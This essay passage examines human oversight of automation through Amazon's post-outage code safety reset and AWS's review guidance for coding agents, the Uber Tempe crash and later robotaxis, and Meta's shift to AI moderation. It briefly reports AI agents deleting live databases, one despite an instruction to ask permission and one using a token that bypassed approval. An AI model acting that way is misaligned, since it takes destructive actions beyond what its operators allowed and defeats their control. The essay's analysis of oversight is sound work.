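According to internal documents reported in the press, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, also announced a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV quotes him calling this "controlled friction" in the most important parts of the shopping experience. Engineers would have to get extra approvals, document their changes, and follow automated reliability checks.

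Docker, a software company that has its own products for confining AI agents, gives the most specific account, saying that two people had to approve every change to these systems. It also blames the outages on AI-written code and repeats the claim about a senior-approval rule, but Amazon denies both.

Amazon's post doesn't mention the reset, and in it Amazon denies introducing "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". That denial could be accurate even if the reset happened, because a two-person rule for every change to a payment system also applies to code written by hand.

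If the reports are right, the extra sign-off restored human authority over a large and valuable part of Amazon's business. The documentation requirement imposed discipline on operators, and the reliability checks added software safeguards. The documents contained no proposal to withdraw the AI tools, and Amazon's critics did not call for it either. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant who had posted about the meeting, told Rogelberg that he objected to speed for its own sake and that deployment "can't be stopped".

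Canadian Occupational Safety called the reset a large experiment in bringing back human checks, but Treadwell had described it as temporary from the start. According to The HR Digest, he wrote that Amazon would meanwhile invest in "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards". A deterministic safeguard applies a fixed rule, such as rejecting any code that contains a password. An agentic one uses AI to judge the work. The plan was therefore for people to review the changes while engineers built software to do more of the checking.

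The reset, counted from its announcement on 10 March, would have ended around 8 June. Neither Amazon nor the press appears to have reported whether it did, whether the two-person rule stayed in place on any of the 335 systems, or whether outages became rarer.

Amazon's later announcements give only indirect clues. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November the company revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. That may reduce the pressure to use AI for its own sake, but it doesn't give anyone the power to block a change. The same article describes an AWS team that took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

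In December, *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presented an AWS technique that combines AI with mathematical reasoning to find very rare bugs in open-source software. AWS appears to have announced it alongside faster tools for coding with agents, based on the title of *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026). Nothing public connects the technique to the reset, though it is the sort of safeguard Treadwell had promised.

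### Amazon's case against constant approval

Brandwine's interview appeared in the month the reset was due to end. He argued that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" because people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but misses a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

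He offered no measurements, but his argument fits the experiments on automation complacency. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, has similarly described cybersecurity as moving from having a human in the loop to having AI lead the defence while humans oversee it.

Brandwine's alternative combines technical limits with personal responsibility. Amazon prohibits certain destructive actions outright, sets a maximum level of access for each agent, and generates narrower permissions for each task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the logs distinguish what an agent did on a user's behalf from what the user did. This addresses a complaint employees made after the Kiro incident. According to Futurism, they said Amazon had treated its AI tools as extensions of their users, with the same permissions.

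Under operator discipline, whoever deploys an agent is responsible for any outage it causes, even if they didn't approve the individual steps. This gives engineers a reason to set agents up carefully, but it could also leave one of them to answer for a decision that nobody saw. IBM says the alternative, putting a human in the loop, can amount to "liability laundering". An engineer could become the scapegoat under either arrangement, so responsibility should depend on what that person could have known and prevented.

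AWS later gave its customers similar advice in more detail. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* describes a way of controlling coding agents that uses three kinds of check:

- Deterministic checks, such as scanners for passwords or known security flaws, block any code that breaks a fixed rule.
- AI checks look for problems that are hard to write as a rule, such as an agent changing files outside its task.
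- Human review covers decisions that need judgment.

Some of these checks apply before or while the agent writes code. A person first approves a specification of what must change and what must stay the same, and the agent gets its own limited credentials instead of the developer's. Other checks apply after the agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the shared code. A second AI screens the request, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the code, because two copies of the same model can miss the same errors.

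AWS also warns that asking a person to approve every change can cause "consent fatigue", and that reviewers can miss things and don't always give the same answer. It therefore tells customers to treat human review as a secondary control that supplements the deterministic checks.

AWS still recommends human approval for most pull requests, with a second reviewer for changes that affect security or involve unfamiliar logic. It suggests one approval after the security scans and another before the code goes live. But it also expects that lower-risk changes might qualify for fully automated approval "as tooling matures", which would leave people reviewing fewer changes. AWS sells an agent and many of the tools that would do the checking, so it has a commercial reason to favour this arrangement.

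Its most useful recommendation may be the narrower one that people should approve irreversible actions. This would have covered the deletions at AWS, Replit and PocketOS. Agents should very rarely need to delete a live database, so reviewers would be less likely to approve such requests by reflex. But the database or the cloud provider's system would have to enforce the approval. Lemkin had already told Replit's agent to ask permission, and the agent at PocketOS found a token that worked without approval.

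### How much code people can check

AWS says that a single agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. If it opens 30 and a careful review of each takes 15 minutes, one person needs seven and a half hours to review them all. Requiring two reviewers doubles that to 15 hours of work. A company can hire more reviewers or slow its agents down, but either would lose some of the savings that led it to buy the agents.

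There is less direct evidence that reviewers are falling behind than confident statements about it suggest. NDTV, citing a report on Amazon's internal documents, says that engineers now release more code because of AI, and that this has caused problems for the traditional review process. People Matters relays the *Guardian*'s interviews with Amazon employees. A software developer in New York said her work had shifted from writing code to fixing an AI assistant's mistakes, and that she and many colleagues didn't feel much faster. These accounts are plausible, but interviews with a few employees can't show how common the problem is.

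Roytburg cites ActivTrak's much larger analysis of 164,000 workers. After workers adopted AI tools, the time they spent on e-mail, messaging and chat more than doubled, and their time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Careful review needs uninterrupted time, so the drop is a bad sign. But ActivTrak sells software that monitors employees, so it benefits when managers worry about how people spend their day. The figures also cover workers generally and don't measure code review.

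Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Quinn argues that mandatory peer review depends on the people the company is laying off. But the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, and there are no public figures on how many of the other people laid off reviewed code.

Senior engineers at Amazon agree that checking has become more important but emphasise different ways of doing it. Werner Vogels, the chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that AI tools make the ability to review and fact-check code more valuable. Marc Brooker, who presented Project C2, argued on SE Radio (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to requirements, design and testing. He wants engineers to write precise specifications and generate tests from them, so they can catch errors without reading every line.

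People who approve a specification have real authority, much like those who give the approval that European rules require before a firm introduces a new trading algorithm. But a specification describes the intended result, and the PocketOS agent caused its damage through a step unrelated to its task. Companies would still need to limit what an agent can do while it works.

Careful human review missed a lot in older software too. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, points out that Microsoft's November 2026 outage did not involve AI agents, and that people had reviewed and tested the faulty software in the old way. He takes this as a reason to worry about weakening the review process further. A defender of AWS's advice could use the same example to argue that human approval was never much of a guarantee.

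Whether people should review every change or only the riskiest depends on how well software can identify the risky ones. Suppose an agent opens 300 pull requests, of which 30 contain a serious fault. Tired reviewers who look at all 300 catch half the faults, or 15. If software instead selects 60 requests that include 20 of the faults, and rested reviewers catch 90% of those, they find 18 with a fifth of the reviews. But if the selection includes only 10 of the faults, they find 9, and the other 20 go live unreviewed. AWS doesn't publish figures on how often its AI screening misses a serious fault, so its customers would have to measure that themselves before letting software approve changes alone.

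## The Uber test-car death in Tempe and the driverless cars that followed

AWS expects people to stop reviewing some of an AI agent's changes as the software improves. Developers of self-driving cars have already made a similar shift. They first tested on public roads with a person in the driver's seat to catch the software's mistakes, and some later removed that person. In between, on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona.

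### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. At 9:58 p.m., the car was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lights.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
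|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Her classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
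| 1.2 | She is a bicycle directly in the car's path, and it is too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path.

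Uber had programmed its software to wait one second before braking very hard to avoid a crash. The delay was meant to rule out a false alarm and give the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert her until the second had passed. If the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, the software slowed it gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph.

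The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking would probably have done much better. In Volvo's simulations, it started only 1.4 seconds before impact but braked hard enough to avoid the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had a commercial interest in the result, but a British research centre got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

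Uber had switched this system off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. These were real technical problems, but Uber had removed an independent safeguard without replacing all of its functions.

### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat alongside and noted unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and using one operator per car let it run more cars.

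The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. On an earlier pass along the same street, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time.

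Uber banned operators from using phones and had a camera pointed at them, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. It therefore knew that some operators were ignoring the rule when it removed the colleague who might have noticed them using a phone.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency explains only part of it, because she started the show before the car reached a public road, which looks more like a decision than a lapse. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and so many uneventful trips probably made the decision feel safe.

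### Blame and criminal charges

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, and the NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

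Johnson and Holloway's analysts tended to divide blame the same way in the Canadian aviation reports. The rest of the NTSB's report focuses more on Uber. Of its 19 findings, 11 concern the company's technology or management and only two concern the operator's attention. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, accused Uber of complacency too, because it had dropped the second operator when everything seemed to be going well.

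Arizona had hardly supervised the tests. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice. One member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without making anyone much safer.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019, the prosecutor in Yavapai County, who had taken the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

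Vasquez is often cited as an example of a moral crumple zone, but the term fits the way the courts treated her and Uber better than it fits her situation in the car. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instruments, she had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal. Her negligence doesn't excuse Uber for relying on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that nearly always drove itself.

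### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed in Pittsburgh that December, it had made changes of almost every kind:

| Change | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|
| Nine months without public testing, then only a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph | Withdrawal |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | Independent safeguard |
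| Software allows for jaywalkers and keeps track of objects when their classification changes | Software safeguard |
| No one-second delay, and hard braking even when it can only soften a crash | Software safeguard |
| Two operators in each car again | Operator discipline |
| Camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away | Operator discipline |
| More training, shorter shifts and regular drug tests | Operator discipline |
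| Any employee can ask for testing to stop over a safety concern | Restored human authority, weakly |

Uber solved the radar problem by moving its own radars to another frequency, and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. In Uber's simulation, its updated software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied in detail.

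People supervised the cars more closely after the crash but gained very little authority. The person behind the wheel had always been able to override the software, and the second operator was mainly there to watch. Employees did gain the right to ask for a halt, but they couldn't order one themselves.

The city of Tempe also removed a decorative brick path on the central reservation that had looked like a route to the spot where Herzberg crossed, and replaced it with rocks that are hard to walk on.

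The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish building a formal system for managing safety, and asked Arizona to require companies to get state approval before testing, with experts assessing each application. It also asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to make companies submit safety assessments and to evaluate them, and asked an association of state motor vehicle officials to encourage other states to adopt approval requirements like those proposed for Arizona. None of the recommendations specified how a test car should brake or how many people it should carry. NHTSA's main order since then, issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes.

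No one can know whether Uber would have kept its remedies, because it sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020. It had expected to finish its safety management system in 2024. Uber's app now offers rides in Waymo's driverless cars in some cities.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

In October 2020, Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car programme, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, near where Herzberg had died. Its main American rival was Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco.

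On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A human driver might not have avoided the first impact, but most drivers who had just hit somebody in front of them would have stopped and looked before moving again. Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to pull over as a precaution, but pulling over made this failure worse, just as Facebook's automatic withdrawal of its routes had worsened its own.

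California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, after a dispute over whether the company had properly disclosed the dragging. The agency said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change how the software responded to a crash. In 2024 it resumed testing with people behind the wheel, which restored human authority for a few months. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

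Narayanan and Kapoor cite driverless-car companies as evidence that the market punishes firms that delegate carelessly. Cruise's closure supports their claim about punishment, but Waymo, the company that gained most from the closure, also operated cars without a human driver.

Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, is an odd counterexample. It started running driverless lorries in Texas in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorries' manufacturer. Aurora said this observer wasn't needed and wouldn't drive, so the software remained in control.

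### Waymo's recalls

A recall of driverless cars is usually a software update that the company sends to its whole fleet. Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck. The larger recalls since late 2025 are a better test of whether such updates work.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars for driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and said it had already installed the fix in November. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.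 Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, so later updates may have helped.

Waymo's first attempt to stop its cars from driving into closed freeway lanes also failed. It suspended freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled almost 4,000 cars in June. The company said it had found "an area of improvement" (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). After it resumed the rides, its cars drove into closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

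On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Officials will decide whether the evidence is good enough, which is the kind of approval process the NTSB had recommended to Arizona.

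Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets and issued two recalls on one day, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One recall concerned closed lanes, a problem for which Waymo has no permanent fix yet. The other concerned cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, which Waymo had fixed before it filed the notice.

In the freeway case, driverless service was withdrawn and people regained some control. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It has therefore brought back the safety driver for the part of the job its software does badly, although it clearly hopes to remove that person again.

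### Help from a distance

A Waymo car with no one at the wheel can request help from a remote human agent when its software has low confidence about what to do. The agent looks through the car's cameras and answers the query or suggests a route. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes, and it can reject the suggestion.

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for roughly 43 cars. That is close to the forty robots assigned to the invented warehouse supervisor. Unlike the supervisor, who had to watch all his robots at once, a Waymo agent responds to one request at a time and so avoids hours of uneventful monitoring.

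The weakness of this arrangement is that the software has to request help. In Tempe, Uber's software didn't identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have left no time for a remote agent to read a request. If a car misreads closed lanes and drives into them, its software may never send one.

Remote agents can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus, and its software prompted an agent to say whether the bus's signals were active. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The car had stopped correctly, so in this case the agent's answer made things worse.

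Too many requests at once can also overwhelm the agents. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars handled more than 7,000 dark junctions, but some requested confirmation before proceeding. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded to the delays with more automation, giving its software more information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed more decisively and with fewer confirmations.

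### Whether Tempe justifies removing the driver

The NTSB's analysis of the Tempe crash gives supporters of driverless cars a good argument. The agency wrote that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse at it as the automation improves. Safety drivers would therefore be least attentive in the most reliable cars. Google's engineers had drawn a similar conclusion from the handoff problem.

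The NTSB criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars, because each person was a layer of protection, and it welcomed the return to two. It also found that one attentive person could have saved Herzberg. Removing a safety driver, even an inattentive one, is therefore safe only if something else replaces the lost protection.

Waymo argues that its software has more than made up the difference. According to Potter, the company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer claims for injuries and 88% fewer for property damage. Insurance claims are useful evidence because they don't depend on which crashes a company decides to report,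 although Waymo's staff helped write the study.

Critics object that deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. Most of Waymo's record also comes from ordinary streets, because it began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a good average doesn't excuse a car that drives negligently in particular situations, such as near a school bus. Waymo says none of the recent closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. The crash figures therefore leave them out, even though road workers could have been in those lanes.

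Despite these objections, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they mostly operate. But to decide whether to remove the safety driver, Waymo would have to compare its driverless cars with the same cars under supervision. A bored safety driver might add almost no safety in general, but one would probably have kept the cars out of closed freeway lanes, where a person often has many seconds to notice the cones.

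The Tempe death therefore supports removing the driver where the software and its backups already do the driver's whole job. Uber's system was far from that point in 2018. Waymo's seems to have reached it on most city streets but not on freeways. Waymo's managers appear to agree, since they have put specialists back behind the wheel on freeways.

American regulators are allowing robotaxi designs that make it harder to return to human drivers. Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reports that in July NHTSA allowed Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in cars that have no steering wheel, once state and local authorities agree. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years. NHTSA has also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals. Waymo could put people back in the driver's seat within days of the freeway incidents because its cars still have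 one. If Zoox had a similar problem, it could take its cars off the road or change their software, but it would need different cars to use human drivers.

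## Facebook and Meta between human and automated moderation

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts break a platform's rules and what to do about them. Facebook has moved this work between people and software several times since 2016. It can return work to people by hiring reviewers, which is easier than fitting steering wheels to Zoox's vehicles. Facebook's parent company, which also owns Instagram, has been called Meta since 2021.

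Moderators can mistakenly leave something harmful up or take something harmless down. Stricter moderation reduces the first mistake but usually increases the second, so a remedy for one complaint often leads to the other.

### Trending Topics and the hiring of reviewers

Facebook used to show a list of popular news topics called Trending. Software suggested the topics, and a small team of contractors chose among them and wrote the descriptions. In May 2016 a former member of the team told a technology news site that colleagues had kept stories popular with conservatives off the list. Facebook said it had found no systematic bias, but in August it dismissed the contractors and left most of the work to software. Within three days, a false story appeared on the list, saying that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The remaining staff only had to confirm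 that a topic matched something in the news, and the story passed because enough websites had repeated it.

Facebook added a software safeguard instead of bringing the editors back, changing Trending to favour topics that several publishers were covering. In 2018 it closed Trending altogether, so the feature was never returned to human control.

Other failures led Facebook to hire more human reviewers. Critics blamed it for spreading false stories and Russian propaganda during the 2016 election, and in the spring of 2017 users posted videos of killings, some of them live. In May 2017, Facebook announced that it would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it had. By the end of 2018, about 30,000 people worked on safety and security. Roughly half of them reviewed content, and many worked for outside contractors. The hiring restored human authority on a large scale, because reviewers decided whether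 posts stayed up.

Facebook was automating moderation at the same time. Of the hate speech it removed in late 2017, its software found about 24% before a user reported it. Two years later, the figure was about 80%.

### The reviewers go home

In March 2020 Facebook sent its reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on software. In Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation*, Berkeley researcher Marc Faddoul called the change a forced experiment and noted that the platforms had apologised in advance for the mistakes they expected.

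Guy Rosen, the vice president responsible for this work, presented the results for April to June in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020). He explained that Facebook relies heavily on people to review content about suicide and child exploitation, and that with fewer reviewers it had acted on less of it. The table combines figures from his post, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2020) and Gizmodo. The figures cover all content that Facebook acted on, mostly by removing it.

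| Type of content | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | About 1 million | 479,000 | −52% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
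| Hate speech, Instagram | 809,000 | 3.3 million | +308% |

The pattern fits Rosen's explanation fairly well, but other factors also affected the numbers. Removals of suicide content on Facebook had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020. The reviewers only went home towards the end of that quarter, so something else must have caused most of that drop. Facebook had also expanded its hate speech detection in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved it in English, so the second quarter had better software as well as fewer reviewers.

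By August, many reviewers were working from home and a smaller number had returned to offices. Rosen attributed an increase in bullying removals on both platforms partly to the reviewers' return. Facebook had never announced that it wanted to manage without reviewers, and they got some of the work back both because the software had gaps and because the company had found ways for them to do it safely.

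### Why removal counts don't measure accuracy

A count of removals includes mistaken removals and leaves out harmful posts that stay up. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful comments in each of two quarters. In the first quarter, a platform removes 700 of them and 50 harmless comments, for a total of 750. In the second, stricter software removes 800 hateful comments and 700 harmless ones, for a total of 1,500. Removals have doubled, but the share of hateful comments caught has risen only from 70% to 80%, and the share of removals that are mistakes has risen from 7% to 47%. The count would also roughly double if the software stayed the same and people posted twice as much hate.

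Facebook also publishes a proactive rate, the share of removed content that it found before a user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, this rose from 89% to 95% between the two quarters. In each quarter, about 1.1 million removals followed a user's report, so nearly all the extra removals came from Facebook's own detection. But the rate covers only removed content. It doesn't show how much hate speech went undetected, or how many of the 13 million extra removals were wrong.

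Prevalence, an estimate of how often users see content that breaks the rules, gives a better idea of what moderators miss. Facebook couldn't calculate it that quarter for adult nudity or for violent and graphic content because it had prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it.

Appeals uncover some wrongful removals, but Facebook couldn't always let users appeal. Users could still say that they disagreed, and Facebook reviewed many of these complaints, but it recorded no appeals on Instagram and very few on Facebook. EFF, an American digital rights group, compared how much content Instagram restored after removing it as terrorist. In the first quarter, users appealed about 8,100 removals, and Instagram restored 500 items after appeals and 190 without one. In the second quarter, it restored 70 items, out of more than 380,000 removals. For child nudity and exploitation, Instagram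 restored 16,200 items after appeals in the first quarter, and it restored only 10 items in the second.

EFF concludes that many more wrongful removals stood, which seems right for Instagram, since its software is unlikely to have become almost perfect in three months. But Facebook restored 533,000 items it had removed as terrorist content in the second quarter without any appeal, compared with 199,000 in total in the first. At least 6% of the second quarter's terrorist content removals were therefore wrong, and Facebook could find some of its mistakes without hearing from users. Restorations are also a poor measure of accuracy, because they rise both when a platform makes more mistakes and when it looks harder for them.

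### Fewer automated removals in 2025

In January 2025 Meta said that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. It blamed rules and systems that had become too complicated and too strict. It said it would stop using software to search for less serious violations and focus its automated searches on terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams.

Meta partly withdrew automation, but human reviewers didn't take over the search for violations. For less serious violations, Meta would now usually wait for a user to report a post. It had also started using language models to give a second opinion before it removed some content. Meta later reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. A large cut in removals would be expected to have that effect even if the software was no better at judging the posts it still checked.

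Politics probably mattered as much as the mistakes. Meta made the announcement about two weeks before Donald Trump, who had long accused it of censoring conservatives, returned to office. On the same day, it said it would end its American fact-checking programme, which closed that April, and it loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Wrongful removals are a good reason to apply rules more carefully, but they don't explain why Meta changed what the rules prohibited. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called the recent elections a cultural tipping point.

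### Automating the risk reviews

A few months later, Meta moved towards automation in a different part of the company, its reviews of new features before launch. Reviewers assessed whether a feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content. Until then, people had done almost all of these reviews, according to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), an NPR report based on internal documents. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them.

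Under these reviews, a person had to approve updates before release. The reviews existed partly because Meta's 2019 settlement with American regulators over privacy failures required it to review new products. The move to automation mainly let product teams launch faster, and no failure by the reviewers seems to have prompted it. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions.

Zvika Krieger, a former Meta director of responsible innovation, agreed that the process could be more efficient. But he warned that if Meta pushed automation too far, "the quality of review and the outcomes are going to suffer," in comments to NPR reprinted by Fortune (2025). His warning is more persuasive for new features than for ordinary moderation. Nobody can read billions of posts, but a company launches far fewer features, and a bad one can affect every user. Human approval tends to work best for decisions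 that are rare and important, like the orders that needed a desk head's agreement at Citigroup.

### Language models replace reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its moderation over the next few years and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors that had supplied reviewers.

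Meta reported promising results from early tests. The new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They found twice as much banned sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports about fake accounts of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. The systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

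The solicitation result is the most useful because it compares software with people on the same job and covers both kinds of mistake. The scam result is also impressive, but it is weak evidence that software can replace the reviewers Meta has. Software can detect a login from a new place followed by a changed password across millions of accounts, which no team of reviewers could have done.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), an AI system must consistently outperform the existing methods in every test before it takes over. People will still write the rules, train and check the systems, and make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account.

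In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025. If that is right, Meta had replaced a great deal of human review before it announced the plan, while publicly describing its advanced systems as experiments.

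Meta told the newspaper that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations. This improvement is much smaller than in the early results for solicitation, and the models can still do worse on some types of content even if they do better on average. Some employees said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, that Meta was moving too fast, and that it didn't measure the models' performance well enough to know how well they worked. Meta rejects these criticisms.

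Meta also uses people to build and test these models. It trains them partly on reviewers' decisions in past appeals, and compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced staff. If people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer examples of how a person would judge new slang or a new kind of scam. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about later generations of plant operators.

### Wrongful bans and the missing appeal

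Someone who loses an account can lose a business with it, so complaints about bans have drawn more attention than complaints about single posts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several cases that the *New York Times* investigated. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, accusing her of fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't ask for another. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

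Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases aren't evidence against the new language models, but they are still evidence about appeals, because a good appeals process would correct a wrongful ban whichever tool caused it.

The central dispute is whether a person decides these appeals. Meta's policy is that people make the final decision, but Constantin describes the rejection of Hanson's appeal as automated. In October the German news site netzpolitik.org asked Meta whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals, and how an appeal could work if the same system that imposed the ban also judged it. Meta didn't answer, according to *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

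The second question matters because a check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first decision. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against wrongful bans. A reviewer who misses one error in ten would restore 900 accounts, while software that repeats its original decision might restore almost none.

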